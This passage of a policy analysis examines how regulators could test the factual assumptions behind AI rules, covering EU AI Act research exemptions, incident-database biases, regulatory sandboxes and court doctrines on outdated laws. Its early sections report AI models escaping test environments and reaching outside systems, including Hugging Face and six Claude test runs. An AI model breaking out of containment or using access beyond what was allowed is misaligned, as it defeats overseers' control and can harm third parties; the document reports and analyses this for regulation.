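The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reads this narrowly, so a model that a company also intends to sell would not qualify. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This second exemption is the harder problem for the Commission, because safety tests before release seem to fit it exactly.

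Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once an escaped model affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interviews, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

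The Commission also told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. This is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. The Act is product legislation, and the timing of most duties depends on when a product reaches the market.

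On the wording alone, Scannell has the better case for a model that nobody has released or used for work. Article 2(8) says that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberate testing outside a laboratory to gather data, which doesn't describe an accident well. But the exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it may not cover further tests on a product already on sale. It may end even earlier, since Pistillo sets out arguments that a company puts a system into service when its own staff start using it for their work.

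Pistillo compares Article 2(8) with EU chemicals law, which treats scientific research more lightly when it takes place "under controlled conditions" and in small quantities. He suggests that control may explain the lighter treatment, since an accident in a controlled experiment should do less damage. Article 2(8) has no such condition. If lawmakers had included a containment requirement, an escape would have ended the exemption, and companies would have had to be able to show beforehand that their tests were contained. Under the official's reading, the Commission can act only after an escape.

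Euronews reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first round of requests to leading providers covers three topics, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In early December the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory would cover the companies' preparations as well as the escapes, but the exemption is a direct obstacle to it.

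### Why a count is not a rate

The number of entries in a database depends on much more than how dangerous a system is. Roughly:

entries = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported × entries per harm

Suppose people use product A a million times and it causes harm once in 10,000 uses, for a total of 100 harms. Journalists like the story, so they report 40 of the harms, and each of those gets two entries in an incident database. Product B is used 100,000 times and causes harm once in 1,000 uses, so it also causes 100 harms. But B is used in the back office of a benefits agency, and only five of its harms become public, with one entry each. The database therefore has 80 entries for A and five for B, which makes A look 16 times worse even though each use of A is a tenth as likely to cause harm.

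NHTSA's crash data have all of these problems. The agency's first release under the crash order, in June 2022, listed 392 driver-assistance crashes, of which 273 involved Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road and receives crash data from them automatically, while some other makers learn of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA warned that the figures were not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the distance they drove. Even Tesla's data have gaps, because its cars mostly send a report when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and only about 18% of police-reported crashes do. A drop in reports after June 2025 might reflect NHTSA's decision to stop collecting reports of crashes that resulted only in a tow.

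The AI Incident Database groups reports by hand to avoid duplicates. The OECD's monitor covers the 2026 tests in several overlapping entries. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers Anthropic's incidents again. A third entry, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), grew out of news about a bill that followed OpenAI's disclosure. The monitor classifies the harm as one to human or fundamental rights in the first entry and as economic and reputational in the second. It also lists the system's task in the second entry as "event/anomaly detection", which would better describe software that detects intrusions than a model that carried one out.

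Under-reporting is probably the largest distortion. Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such events, and Euronews (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Independent experts who advise the Commission have raised concerns that many incidents go unreported. The Anthropic cases show that a company may also fail to report an incident because it doesn't know it happened. These distortions would also affect any scheme that revised a rule after a set number of incidents.

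Anthropic published the number of test runs it reviewed as well as the number of cases it found, which is rare. Its staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found that six had reached outsiders' systems, or about one in 23,500. The true rate could be higher, because the review may have missed some cases. The figure could also understate the risk when a barrier fails. If the machines were open to the internet in only one run in a hundred, the rate among those runs was about one in 235. The six runs amount to three incidents, because four of them reached the same organisation.

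One well-documented exception is enough to refute the claim that "a system under test cannot affect outsiders", however rare such exceptions are. The Hugging Face case is good evidence against the claim because OpenAI confirmed it despite a strong incentive to deny it. A legislator can conclude that the law should no longer assume tests are contained, and may reasonably act on that alone if a single escape could do great damage. The case doesn't show that escapes are common, or that they are more common at OpenAI than at a competitor that has disclosed nothing.

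### Recording what the person did

Existing databases don't record human involvement well enough to test most premises about oversight. The AI Incident Database comes closest. Some of its incidents are coded under a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which distinguishes systems that act without human oversight at the time, systems that act under it, and systems that only support a person's decision. But the scheme describes how the system was set up, so the code would be the same whether an official had four seconds or an hour for each file.

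The OECD's two entries on the 2026 tests list industries, affected groups, types of harm, business functions and system tasks, but neither has a field for whether anyone was supervising. NHTSA's form has fields for the type of driver or operator in charge and whether the automated system was on, but none for whether the driver was paying attention. That information may be in the written narrative, which companies can ask NHTSA to withhold as confidential business information.

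Several proposals would help. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need about automated vehicles, including who or what was in control and how often and how long the driver acted. For AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools, most of which public reports leave out. CSET's *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) recommends a common set of components for mandatory reports, including the context of the harm, and combining those reports with voluntary and citizen reports.

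None of these lists is aimed at factual premises. A regulator who wanted to test them could add a few fields:

| Field | Premise it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Who was supposed to be supervising, and how many cases or agents that person had at the time | Someone had the capacity to review |
| What the person could see before the harm | The error was detectable |
| Time between the first visible sign and the harm | An attentive person could have stepped in |
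| What the person did, according to logs | The person actually reviewed the output |
| Who noticed the problem, and how long afterwards | The organisation would detect a failure |
| Total uses or test runs in the same period | None directly, but it allows a rate |

Reports of near misses would fill the biggest gap, since they show oversight working. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others in American aviation, whom it has no power to punish. An equivalent for AI could collect reports from caseworkers, doctors or test engineers who caught an error in time, although people would still report only the cases they noticed and thought worth reporting.

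Companies have a stake in what incident reports say, as they do with surveys. Writing "the operator failed to intervene" protects a provider better than writing "the operator had two seconds", so regulators should ask for times and log entries before they ask for causes. Hindsight can also distort the analysis, because a hazard looks more obvious to someone who knows the outcome. Two people could code each incident separately, with some harmless cases mixed in and the outcomes hidden where possible.

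## Regulatory sandboxes and supervised trials

Incident reports reach a regulator after something has gone wrong, and they often lack the facts needed to test a rule's assumptions. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed, and the regulator can decide beforehand what to record. A sandbox could show whether people review AI outputs as a rule assumes they do. The best-documented sandboxes have mostly tested the software and left out the people who check it.

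### From application to exit report

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, has run a sandbox called the AI Airlock since 2024. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes how the second phase went:

1. Developers had three weeks in the summer of 2025 to apply and name the regulatory problem they faced. MHRA received 51 applications, about three quarters of them from micro or small companies.
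2. MHRA interviewed a shortlist and chose seven products that between them raised three regulatory problems.
3. MHRA and the developers agreed on test plans, and MHRA looked for places where the rules were ambiguous, incomplete or out of date.
4. Three developers tested their products on data. All seven products went through workshops in February 2026 with clinicians, patients, other regulators and technical experts.
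5. Each developer wrote up its own results, and MHRA drew recommendations from them.

A sandbox can help firms comply with the rules and help the regulator learn whether the rules work, but these aims require different evidence. A firm wants to know whether its product meets the requirements, and it considers the sandbox a success if the product reaches the market. To test a rule, the regulator has to find out what happens when a firm complies fully, so the most useful result for the regulator is a compliant product that still does harm.

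### Sandboxes in the AI Act

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act lists legal certainty for firms, faster access to the market and "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the purposes of a sandbox.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 57 | Each member state must have at least one national sandbox, alone or with others. The firm and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority writes an exit report on the results and lessons. |
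| 58 | The European Commission sets common rules on eligibility, application, monitoring and exit. Authorities must answer applicants within three months, and small firms normally take part free of charge. |
| 59 | Inside a sandbox, developers may reuse personal data that someone lawfully collected for another purpose, if the system serves a substantial public interest and strict conditions are met. |
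| 60 | Providers may test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months, with an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. |

Sandboxes differ in how far they relax the rules. Under the AI Act, authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the Act if it follows their guidance and keeps to the agreed plan, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text. The participant remains liable for any damage to others. Article 59 relaxes the rules further by permitting a use of personal data that might otherwise be unlawful.

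Article 57 also requires national authorities to report every year to the Commission's AI Office and to the board of member states' representatives. These reports must cover incidents and lessons learnt and, where relevant, recommend how to apply or revise the Act. An authority that found a rule resting on a false assumption could therefore report it officially, although the Commission need only take the reports into account "where appropriate". Authorities must publish the annual reports or abstracts of them, but an exit report on a single firm becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree.

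The 2026 amendments gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to set up their sandboxes, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The first annual report is due a year after a sandbox opens. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, its first report will be due in August 2028, eight months after the high-risk rules start to apply to uses such as recruitment and benefits. Lessons from that sandbox would come too late to correct those rules before they take effect.

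Access to real-world testing and sandboxes has been wider since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. A new paragraph reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, which would mainly serve firms that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

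Article 60's safeguards make it harder to test how well human oversight works in ordinary use. Suitably qualified people must oversee the trial, and the system's outputs must be reversible or possible to disregard. These conditions protect the people involved, but they also mean that the overseers may be more capable, and their mistakes easier to undo, than in an ordinary benefits office. A good result would show what oversight can achieve when someone has made sure that the overseers are competent.

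### The note-taking software in the AI Airlock

TORTUS, a British company, makes an "ambient scribe", which listens to a medical consultation and drafts a clinical note. The clinician must review the draft before it goes into the patient's record. The company had registered the product as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, in which manufacturers certify their own products. It joined the Airlock to study whether the software goes beyond documentation and gives clinical advice.

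MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes an account by the company TORTUS of its own tests. TORTUS looked for statements in the drafts that the consultation didn't support, and used a language model to assess whether each could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. It compared drafts with and without two safeguards, one that removes unsupported statements and one that blocks improper instructions that a clinician types into the software.

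| Drafts with at least one such statement | Both safeguards off | Both safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations | 56% | 10% |
| Real consultations | 39% | 20% |

The filter on typed instructions worked well in the simulations but made no significant difference in real consultations. TORTUS had put a problematic instruction into every simulated consultation, but real clinicians rarely type such instructions. A developer that had tested only in simulations would have overestimated how much the filter helped patients.

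With both safeguards on, a fifth of the real drafts still contained a statement that might affect care. Whether those statements reach the patient's record depends on the clinician, and TORTUS didn't measure what clinicians did with them. Workshop participants suggested recording how long clinicians take to edit and approve a note, but the company reported no review times. It tested whether its safeguards would reduce errors but set no threshold at which the product's classification would be wrong.

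MHRA nevertheless concluded from the workshops that reviewers may check less carefully once a product has proved reliable, so human oversight "may be inadequate to treat as a 'fixed' safety control". This is plausible, and it fits the testers who refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session with Anthropic's coding agent. But it rests on what workshop experts expected, because the Airlock didn't follow any clinicians over time.

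The Airlock was better at finding assumptions in the rules, much as Volpe did for cars. MHRA's guidance on intended purpose largely assumes that a product's functions stay fixed. The rules on monitoring devices after sale assume that a change in performance is a distinct, noticeable event. Numan, a digital health company, brought a weight-loss coaching chatbot to show how a product can change without any such event. Each feature Numan was considering, such as remembering past conversations or explaining blood tests, might be low-risk alone, but workshop participants thought that together they made the chatbot look like a medical device.

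### What became of the Airlock's findings

No published document shows that an Airlock finding changed a British rule, though there are three possible cases.

MHRA recommended new provisions for "predetermined change control plans", which let a manufacturer agree future software updates with an assessor in advance. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that draft regulations published in 2026 include them. But NHS guidance on digital regulation traces the idea to the American FDA, and MHRA had already issued principles on such plans. The Airlock probably didn't prompt the change, though it may have improved the details.

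MHRA also recommended updating its guidance on which software counts as a medical device. In July 2026 it published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which covers scribes like the one in the Airlock. The timing suggests a connection, and both documents warn that a disclaimer doesn't settle what a product is for. However, the guidance doesn't mention the Airlock in the account of its development and purpose.

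Under this guidance, a scribe that only summarises a consultation is not a medical device. The guidance gives five examples of products outside the device rules, and in all of them a clinician reviews the output. Unintended outputs don't by themselves give a product a medical purpose, although manufacturers are expected to design against them. MHRA couldn't have classified scribes by their error rates, because the legal definition it was applying depends on what the manufacturer intends. But patients now rely on a clinician's review to catch errors in products outside the device rules, a month after MHRA warned that such review may weaken with use.

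The third case is the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the government on new rules. MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) says that the Airlock contributed directly to the Commission's evidence. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission published its recommendations in September 2026, including a staged route to market and greater use of sandboxes. The government had not yet responded at publication.

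Participants noticed the gap between findings and rules. Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated the second phase for MHRA, found that they were very satisfied with how it was run but most consistently asked for clearer guidance to come out of it. Technical experts also wanted 6 to 12 months for testing. MHRA has since secured three years of funding, and MHRA's *AI Airlock* says the third phase, launched in October 2026, will focus on monitoring devices after sale. That would be a good opportunity to follow reviewers long enough to see whether their attention declines.

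### Live testing at the Financial Conduct Authority

The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme helps firms test AI that they are ready to use with customers. Seven firms joined the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI*. Their products include tools for resolving debts and giving financial advice. The tests cover how firms govern and evaluate these tools and monitor them in use. Advai, a company that specialises in testing AI, provides technical help. A second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, started in April 2026.

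The scheme has not yet led to a documented change in an FCA rule. The FCA (2026) promised a report on good and poor practice later that year and an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. A rule change seems unlikely, because the FCA told the Prime Minister it would avoid additional regulations for AI by relying on existing frameworks. The scheme is therefore designed mainly to help firms apply the present rules.

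It could still test those rules, including their assumption that firms can assess the technology they buy. The regulators' 2026 survey has already cast doubt on that assumption. The FCA could ask each participant to predict where a supplier's model will fail, then have Advai check the predictions. If well-resourced banks failed at this even with expert help, the FCA would have good reason to doubt that smaller firms can do it.

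### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah relaxes rules for individual companies. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs "regulatory mitigation agreements", which can include time to correct a violation and special terms on fines, according to the National Law Review. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and software that helps diagnose dental conditions. In January 2026 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. The AI may not issue new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs.

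The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that, after about three months, the pilot was still in the first of its three phases, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and the clinicians disagreed, and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had no robust evidence of benefits and wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions, so it did not yet have a finding that could justify changing a prescribing rule.

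The absence of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of renewals. If 300 requests had produced no serious incident, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, whereas 30,000 without one would lower that limit to 0.01%. The disagreements are also weaker evidence than they look, because clinicians who see the AI's recommendation first may agree with some of its mistakes. A blind second review of a random sample of requests would also help with this.

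The pilot is meant to lead to renewals without a clinician's prior approval. The ordinary rule is based on the assumption that a clinician's authorisation prevents harm. To test this, the office would need to know how often clinicians stop harmful renewals and how often they delay or refuse ones that patients need. An exemption can provide that comparison if the requests that go to a clinician are chosen at random. If the company instead moves on to the next phase, a change in results might be due to different patients or a newer model.

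In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), noting that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. Involving the board earlier might not have won its support, but its members could have said beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

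### How to test a premise in a sandbox

MHRA's guidance on scribes offers a premise that a sandbox could test. The regulator would need to settle four things before the trial begins:

1. The premise, in terms that could turn out to be false. Here it might be that clinicians with their normal workload remove unsupported statements that could affect care before they save a note.
2. The record of who acts on each output. The software would keep the draft and the saved note, log when the clinician opened and approved it, and identify who made each change.
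3. The users. Every clinician in a random selection of practices should take part, with the usual number of appointments and no extra training. The trial should compare their first month with their sixth.
4. The result that would count against the rule. The regulator might decide that the premise fails if clinicians catch clearly less than 80% of these statements, with a stricter limit for dangerous ones.

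If the drafts are like those TORTUS measured, about 200 in every 1,000 will contain a statement that might affect care. Assuming one such statement per draft, if clinicians correct 140 of the 200, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 76%. The whole interval is below 80%, so the result counts against the rule. A trial with 150 drafts might yield 30 such statements and 21 corrections, which is also 70%, but the interval would run from about 52% to 83%. That range includes 80%, so the result would be inconclusive. Even the larger trial would need many clinicians, because a few careless ones could account for most of the misses.

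Setting the threshold in advance matters because people can make almost any catch rate sound acceptable afterwards. A regulator that has just exempted scribes could call 70% "substantial protection", while a critic could call it "three errors in ten missed". Choosing 80% is a value judgement that the regulator should make openly, perhaps after measuring how many errors clinicians make in notes they write themselves. Clinicians in the Airlock acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription.

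Such a trial would be more intrusive than the one TORTUS ran, which processed real consultations without storing them. Independent doctors would have to compare saved notes with recordings, and patients would need to agree to the recordings. A language model could pick out suspect statements, but the Airlock found that a model's judgement isn't enough by itself, so the doctors should also check some notes that it passed. They would have to check notes soon after clinicians saved them, since nobody could leave a known error in a patient's record for the sake of the study.

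### Can a regulator trust what it learns?

Firms choose whether to apply, and regulators choose among the applicants. A company whose customers ignore its warnings has little reason to volunteer for supervision. The Airlock's applicants were mostly small companies with products still in development, while the FCA's groups include some of Britain's largest banks. Neither group is a fair sample of the firms that the rules cover.

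Participants probably also behave better than usual, as officials apparently did in the Colorado unemployment trial. A clinician is likely to read her notes more carefully if she knows that doctors will compare them with a recording.

The results are still useful because these biases mostly point in the same direction. If motivated volunteers under supervision miss 30% of the errors, ordinary users probably miss at least as many, so the trial is strong evidence against the premise. If the volunteers catch 95%, the regulator has learned only that good review is possible. However, some firms enter a sandbox because their product is unusually difficult, and failures in their trials may be weak evidence about simpler products.

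Random inspections would help the regulator check whether good sandbox results hold elsewhere. After the trial, it could take the same measurements, at short notice, at a random sample of organisations that never applied. If reviewers at those organisations caught 60% of errors and those in the sandbox caught 95%, the regulator would know not to base a rule on the higher figure. These inspections require legal powers and staff that a voluntary scheme does not provide.

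Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking a trial's findings. Some regulators publish more than the AI Act requires. MHRA published 160 pages of case studies, including unflattering figures, and Utah has posted its agreement with Doctronic, summaries of the company's reports and the correspondence with the medical board. Compulsory publication would prevent bad results from being withheld, but it might also deter the firms with the most to reveal. A regulator could reduce this deterrent by publishing the premise, the threshold and the number of cases before the trial, and the result for the rule afterwards, while withholding source code and trade secrets. With only seven participants, though, readers could often guess which firm did badly.

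Regulators may also grow close to the firms they work with. The Airlock's evaluators praised it as a trusted space for open discussion, but that trust could make a regulator reluctant to embarrass a partner. Participants can have a stake in the rule too. TORTUS would gain from a stricter rule that its own tests helped to justify. It argued in its report that unsupported statements could move a Class I scribe into Class IIa, where an outside body must certify the product. The company obtained Class IIa certification in June 2026. In TORTUS's *How to buy AVT* (2026), its chief executive declared his conflict of interest, then advised hospitals to buy only products with that certification.

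The MHRA doesn't seem to have been captured here, since its July guidance left simple scribes outside the device rules. But the company ran the tests, analysed them and gave the first account of the results. Woodnewton, which was independent, evaluated only how well the programme ran and what participants thought of it. It would be better to have the measurements done by a team that neither selected nor advised the firms, and to let sceptics such as Utah's medical board help set the threshold.

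## What existing law does when a rule's facts change

Suppose a health regulator runs the scribe trial properly and finds that clinicians miss 30% of the statements that could affect care. The rule that relies on their review stays in force until a court sets it aside, an agency or legislature amends it, or it expires.

### American statutes that outlive their facts

Government workers crowded into Washington during the First World War, and in 1919 Congress created a commission that could cut rents there. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Block v. Hirsh* (1921) as a temporary measure. Congress extended the law twice, declaring in May 1922 that the emergency continued. In August 1922, the commission cut rents at the Chastleton apartment building. Its new owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over.

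In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Holmes wrote that a law that depends on an emergency or "other certain state of facts" may cease to operate once the facts change, even if it was valid when passed. He added that courts should respect what a legislature declares about the present, short of an obvious mistake, but that a declaration about the future "can be no more than prophecy". The Court thought the facts of 1924 no longer supported the law at issue. But the case depended on conditions in 1922, so the Court sent the question to a lower court that could take evidence. Less than four weeks later, Congress declared another emergency and extended the law to May 1925. The local courts then had to consider the question again, according to *District of Columbia v. McKee*, a decision of the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia.

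*United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) made the principle general. The Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk", which is skimmed milk with added vegetable fat, but said that a litigant could challenge a statute by showing that its supporting facts had ceased to exist. Such a challenge is difficult because the statute stands if the facts are even debatable. A manufacturer succeeded against the same ban in 1972, 49 years after Congress passed it, when a federal court in Illinois found that shops were lawfully selling similar products, so the ban no longer prevented confusion. The test became even harder to meet in 1993, when the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on rational speculation without evidence.

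The doctrine also helps only people whom a law restricts, such as landlords and milk companies. A benefits claimant whose file nobody read would complain instead that the law does too little for her. The American constitution rarely obliges the government to protect people from private harm, so a protective law doesn't become invalid just because it no longer protects anyone. A New York employer could try to argue that Local Law 144 rests on false premises, but a job applicant couldn't use that argument to get a better law.

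### American agencies that must explain themselves

Agencies have less freedom than Congress because they must give reasons for their rules. In 1972 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited which distant television stations a cable company could carry. The limits came from an industry compromise meant to help a new copyright law through Congress. Congress passed that law in 1976, but the FCC refused to reconsider the limits. In *Geller v. FCC* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a regulation, like a statute, can't outlast its premise, and ordered the FCC to determine whether its rules still served the public. The FCC repealed the main restrictions in 1980, but it was already studying them when the court ruled, so the decision may only have sped up the repeal.

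*Bechtel v. FCC* (1992) concerned a premise much like those in AI rules. Since 1965 the FCC had favoured applicants for broadcasting licences who promised to run their stations in person, because it assumed they would serve listeners better. One applicant who made no such promise, Susan Bechtel, argued that the assumption was wrong. The court held that changed circumstances can oblige an agency to reconsider a settled policy or explain why it won't. The FCC chose to explain, and in a second ruling in 1993 the court struck the policy down, partly because the FCC had gathered no evidence in 28 years that the policy worked.

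Both cases removed burdens, but the same doctrine can strengthen a safeguard. The Department of Agriculture used to let trainers of show horses fasten chains of up to ten ounces around the animals' legs. A study at Auburn University then found that ten-ounce chains caused bleeding and inflammation. The department declined to change its rule, and in *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), the same appeals court found its explanation inadequate. The department lowered the limit to six ounces in 1988. Of these cases, this one comes closest to what a sandbox or planted-error experiment might achieve, because an experiment had tested the exact assumption behind the rule.

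However, somebody has to petition the agency first, and courts seldom overturn a refusal to start rulemaking. Even a petitioner who wins usually gets only a new decision, and the agency may keep the rule if it finds better reasons. Agencies also can't change statutes, so if a trial showed that clinicians miss half of all unsuitable antibiotic suggestions, the FDA could tighten its guidance, but only Congress could change the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act. A petitioner would also struggle to challenge the FDA's January 2026 decision on single recommendations, because it is a decision not to enforce, and American courts presume they can't review those.

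### Germany's duty to correct

German constitutional law goes further, because the state has a duty to protect life and health. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law under which the authorities had licensed a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. It accepted that parliament had to decide when nobody could be sure how dangerous such reactors were. But it added that the constitution may require parliament to review a law if developments nobody could foresee when it was passed decisively call its basis into question.

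Later cases turned this into a duty to observe a law's effects and correct mistaken forecasts. In its 1993 abortion judgment, the court told parliament to ensure that the authorities collected the data needed to judge whether the new rules worked. An American court can strike down an agency's policy for lack of evidence, as in *Bechtel*, but it has no comparable power to make Congress gather evidence.

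How readily Germany's constitutional court intervenes when a law becomes outdated depends on the right at stake. Residents near Düsseldorf airport argued that the law on aircraft noise had fallen behind the growth in jet traffic. In 1981 the court agreed that parliament might have to improve an outdated law, but said it would intervene only if parliament had evidently failed in its duty, and the residents lost. The court reviews restrictions on voting rights much more strictly. In 2011 it struck down the 5% threshold that parties needed to win German seats in the European Parliament, which it had upheld in 1979, because it found that current conditions no longer justified it. A complaint about ineffective human oversight would probably resemble the noise case, since parliament could point to the safeguards it had adopted.

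The German court also can't order the EU's legislature to correct the AI Act. The EU Court of Justice has recognised a weaker duty. In a 2006 case about slaughtering cattle exposed to mad cow disease, it said EU institutions must get rules amended when new information changes the perception of a risk, but it upheld the slaughter rule.

### What the Commission can change alone

The AI Act sets its own timetable for reviews in *Article 112*. The European Commission can also amend some parts of the Act through delegated acts, which change the details of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, normally have three months to block one.

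| Provision | Who acts | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 112(1), yearly check of the prohibited and high-risk uses | The Commission must report | Any relevant source, including the views of member states and Parliament | Both lists stay as they are |
| Article 7, high-risk uses | The Commission may add, modify or remove uses within eight areas | For an addition, a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed | The list stays as it is |
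| Article 6(7), exemptions from the high-risk category | The Commission must delete a condition | "Concrete and reliable evidence" that protecting people requires it | The exemption stays |
| Article 51(3), threshold for the most powerful models | The Commission must amend it "when necessary" | Technical developments such as more efficient algorithms | The threshold stays |
| Article 112(2) and (3), wider reviews | The Commission must report by August 2028 and August 2029, then every four years | As for the yearly check | The Act stays as it is |

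Article 6(7) applies most directly to false assumptions about use. If field studies in several countries found that caseworkers read exempt software's summaries instead of the files, the Commission would have to consider whether to delete the exemption for preparatory tasks.

None of these powers would let the Commission rewrite Article 14, although the evidence against premises about human oversight is stronger than the evidence on most other premises. The amended Act's list of powers, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a new one to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to certain products where other product law protects people at least as well. So the Commission can narrow the oversight duty for those products on its own, but it needs Parliament and the Council to strengthen it. It can still revise its guidelines on how to apply the article.

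The EU's courts can rule that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a 2013 deadline to set criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission still didn't adopt the criteria for biocides until 2017. Wording such as "when necessary" and "concrete and reliable evidence" leaves far more room for argument than the fixed deadline in the biocides law.

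### The first yearly review

The European Commission published its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* in May 2026, almost 22 months after the AI Act entered into force. The report drew on meetings with member states, a public consultation that received 547 responses, and 3,791 entries in the OECD's incident monitor from January 2024 to May 2025.

In the consultation, respondents who didn't comment on the lists were counted with those who said the lists were sufficient. About 20% wanted changes to the high-risk list, and slightly more than 10% wanted new prohibitions.

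Commission staff sorted the incidents by the part of the Act that might cover them. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU law, and about 30% (roughly 1,100) seemed relevant enough to study closely. The Commission acknowledged that the short summaries often lacked the detail needed to classify an incident.

The review identified one potential gap, concerning systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. It left other subjects for monitoring, including therapy chatbots whose makers present them as wellbeing tools. It proposed no change to the high-risk list, and many member states thought it was too early for any change because the high-risk rules did not apply yet.

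This reasoning is fair for questions about how the Act works, but it sets a standard that some proposals cannot meet. Several respondents wanted a ban on emotion recognition in migration control, which the Act treats as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that high-risk classification fails to protect people's rights. No such evidence could exist, because no provider had yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. Researchers can test premises about human ability without waiting for the rules to apply. For example, they can measure how often a caseworker catches a system's errors whether or not Article 14 applies to her office. The Commission's three sources included no such experiments, and no field studies or usage logs.

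### Thresholds for powerful models

Legislators also use computing power as a stand-in for danger. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and so comes under the strictest duties. Under Article 51(3), reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission is expected to keep this figure in line with the state of the art.

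France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Some experts, including Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The omnibus amendments that summer did not change the threshold. The Commission could have acted without new legislation, and everyone involved knew that the threshold's technical premise was out of date.

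An outdated threshold can also miss dangerous models. The European Commission may designate a model below the threshold, and its guidance says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. But the Commission calls its views on AI agents preliminary and says it is monitoring developments.

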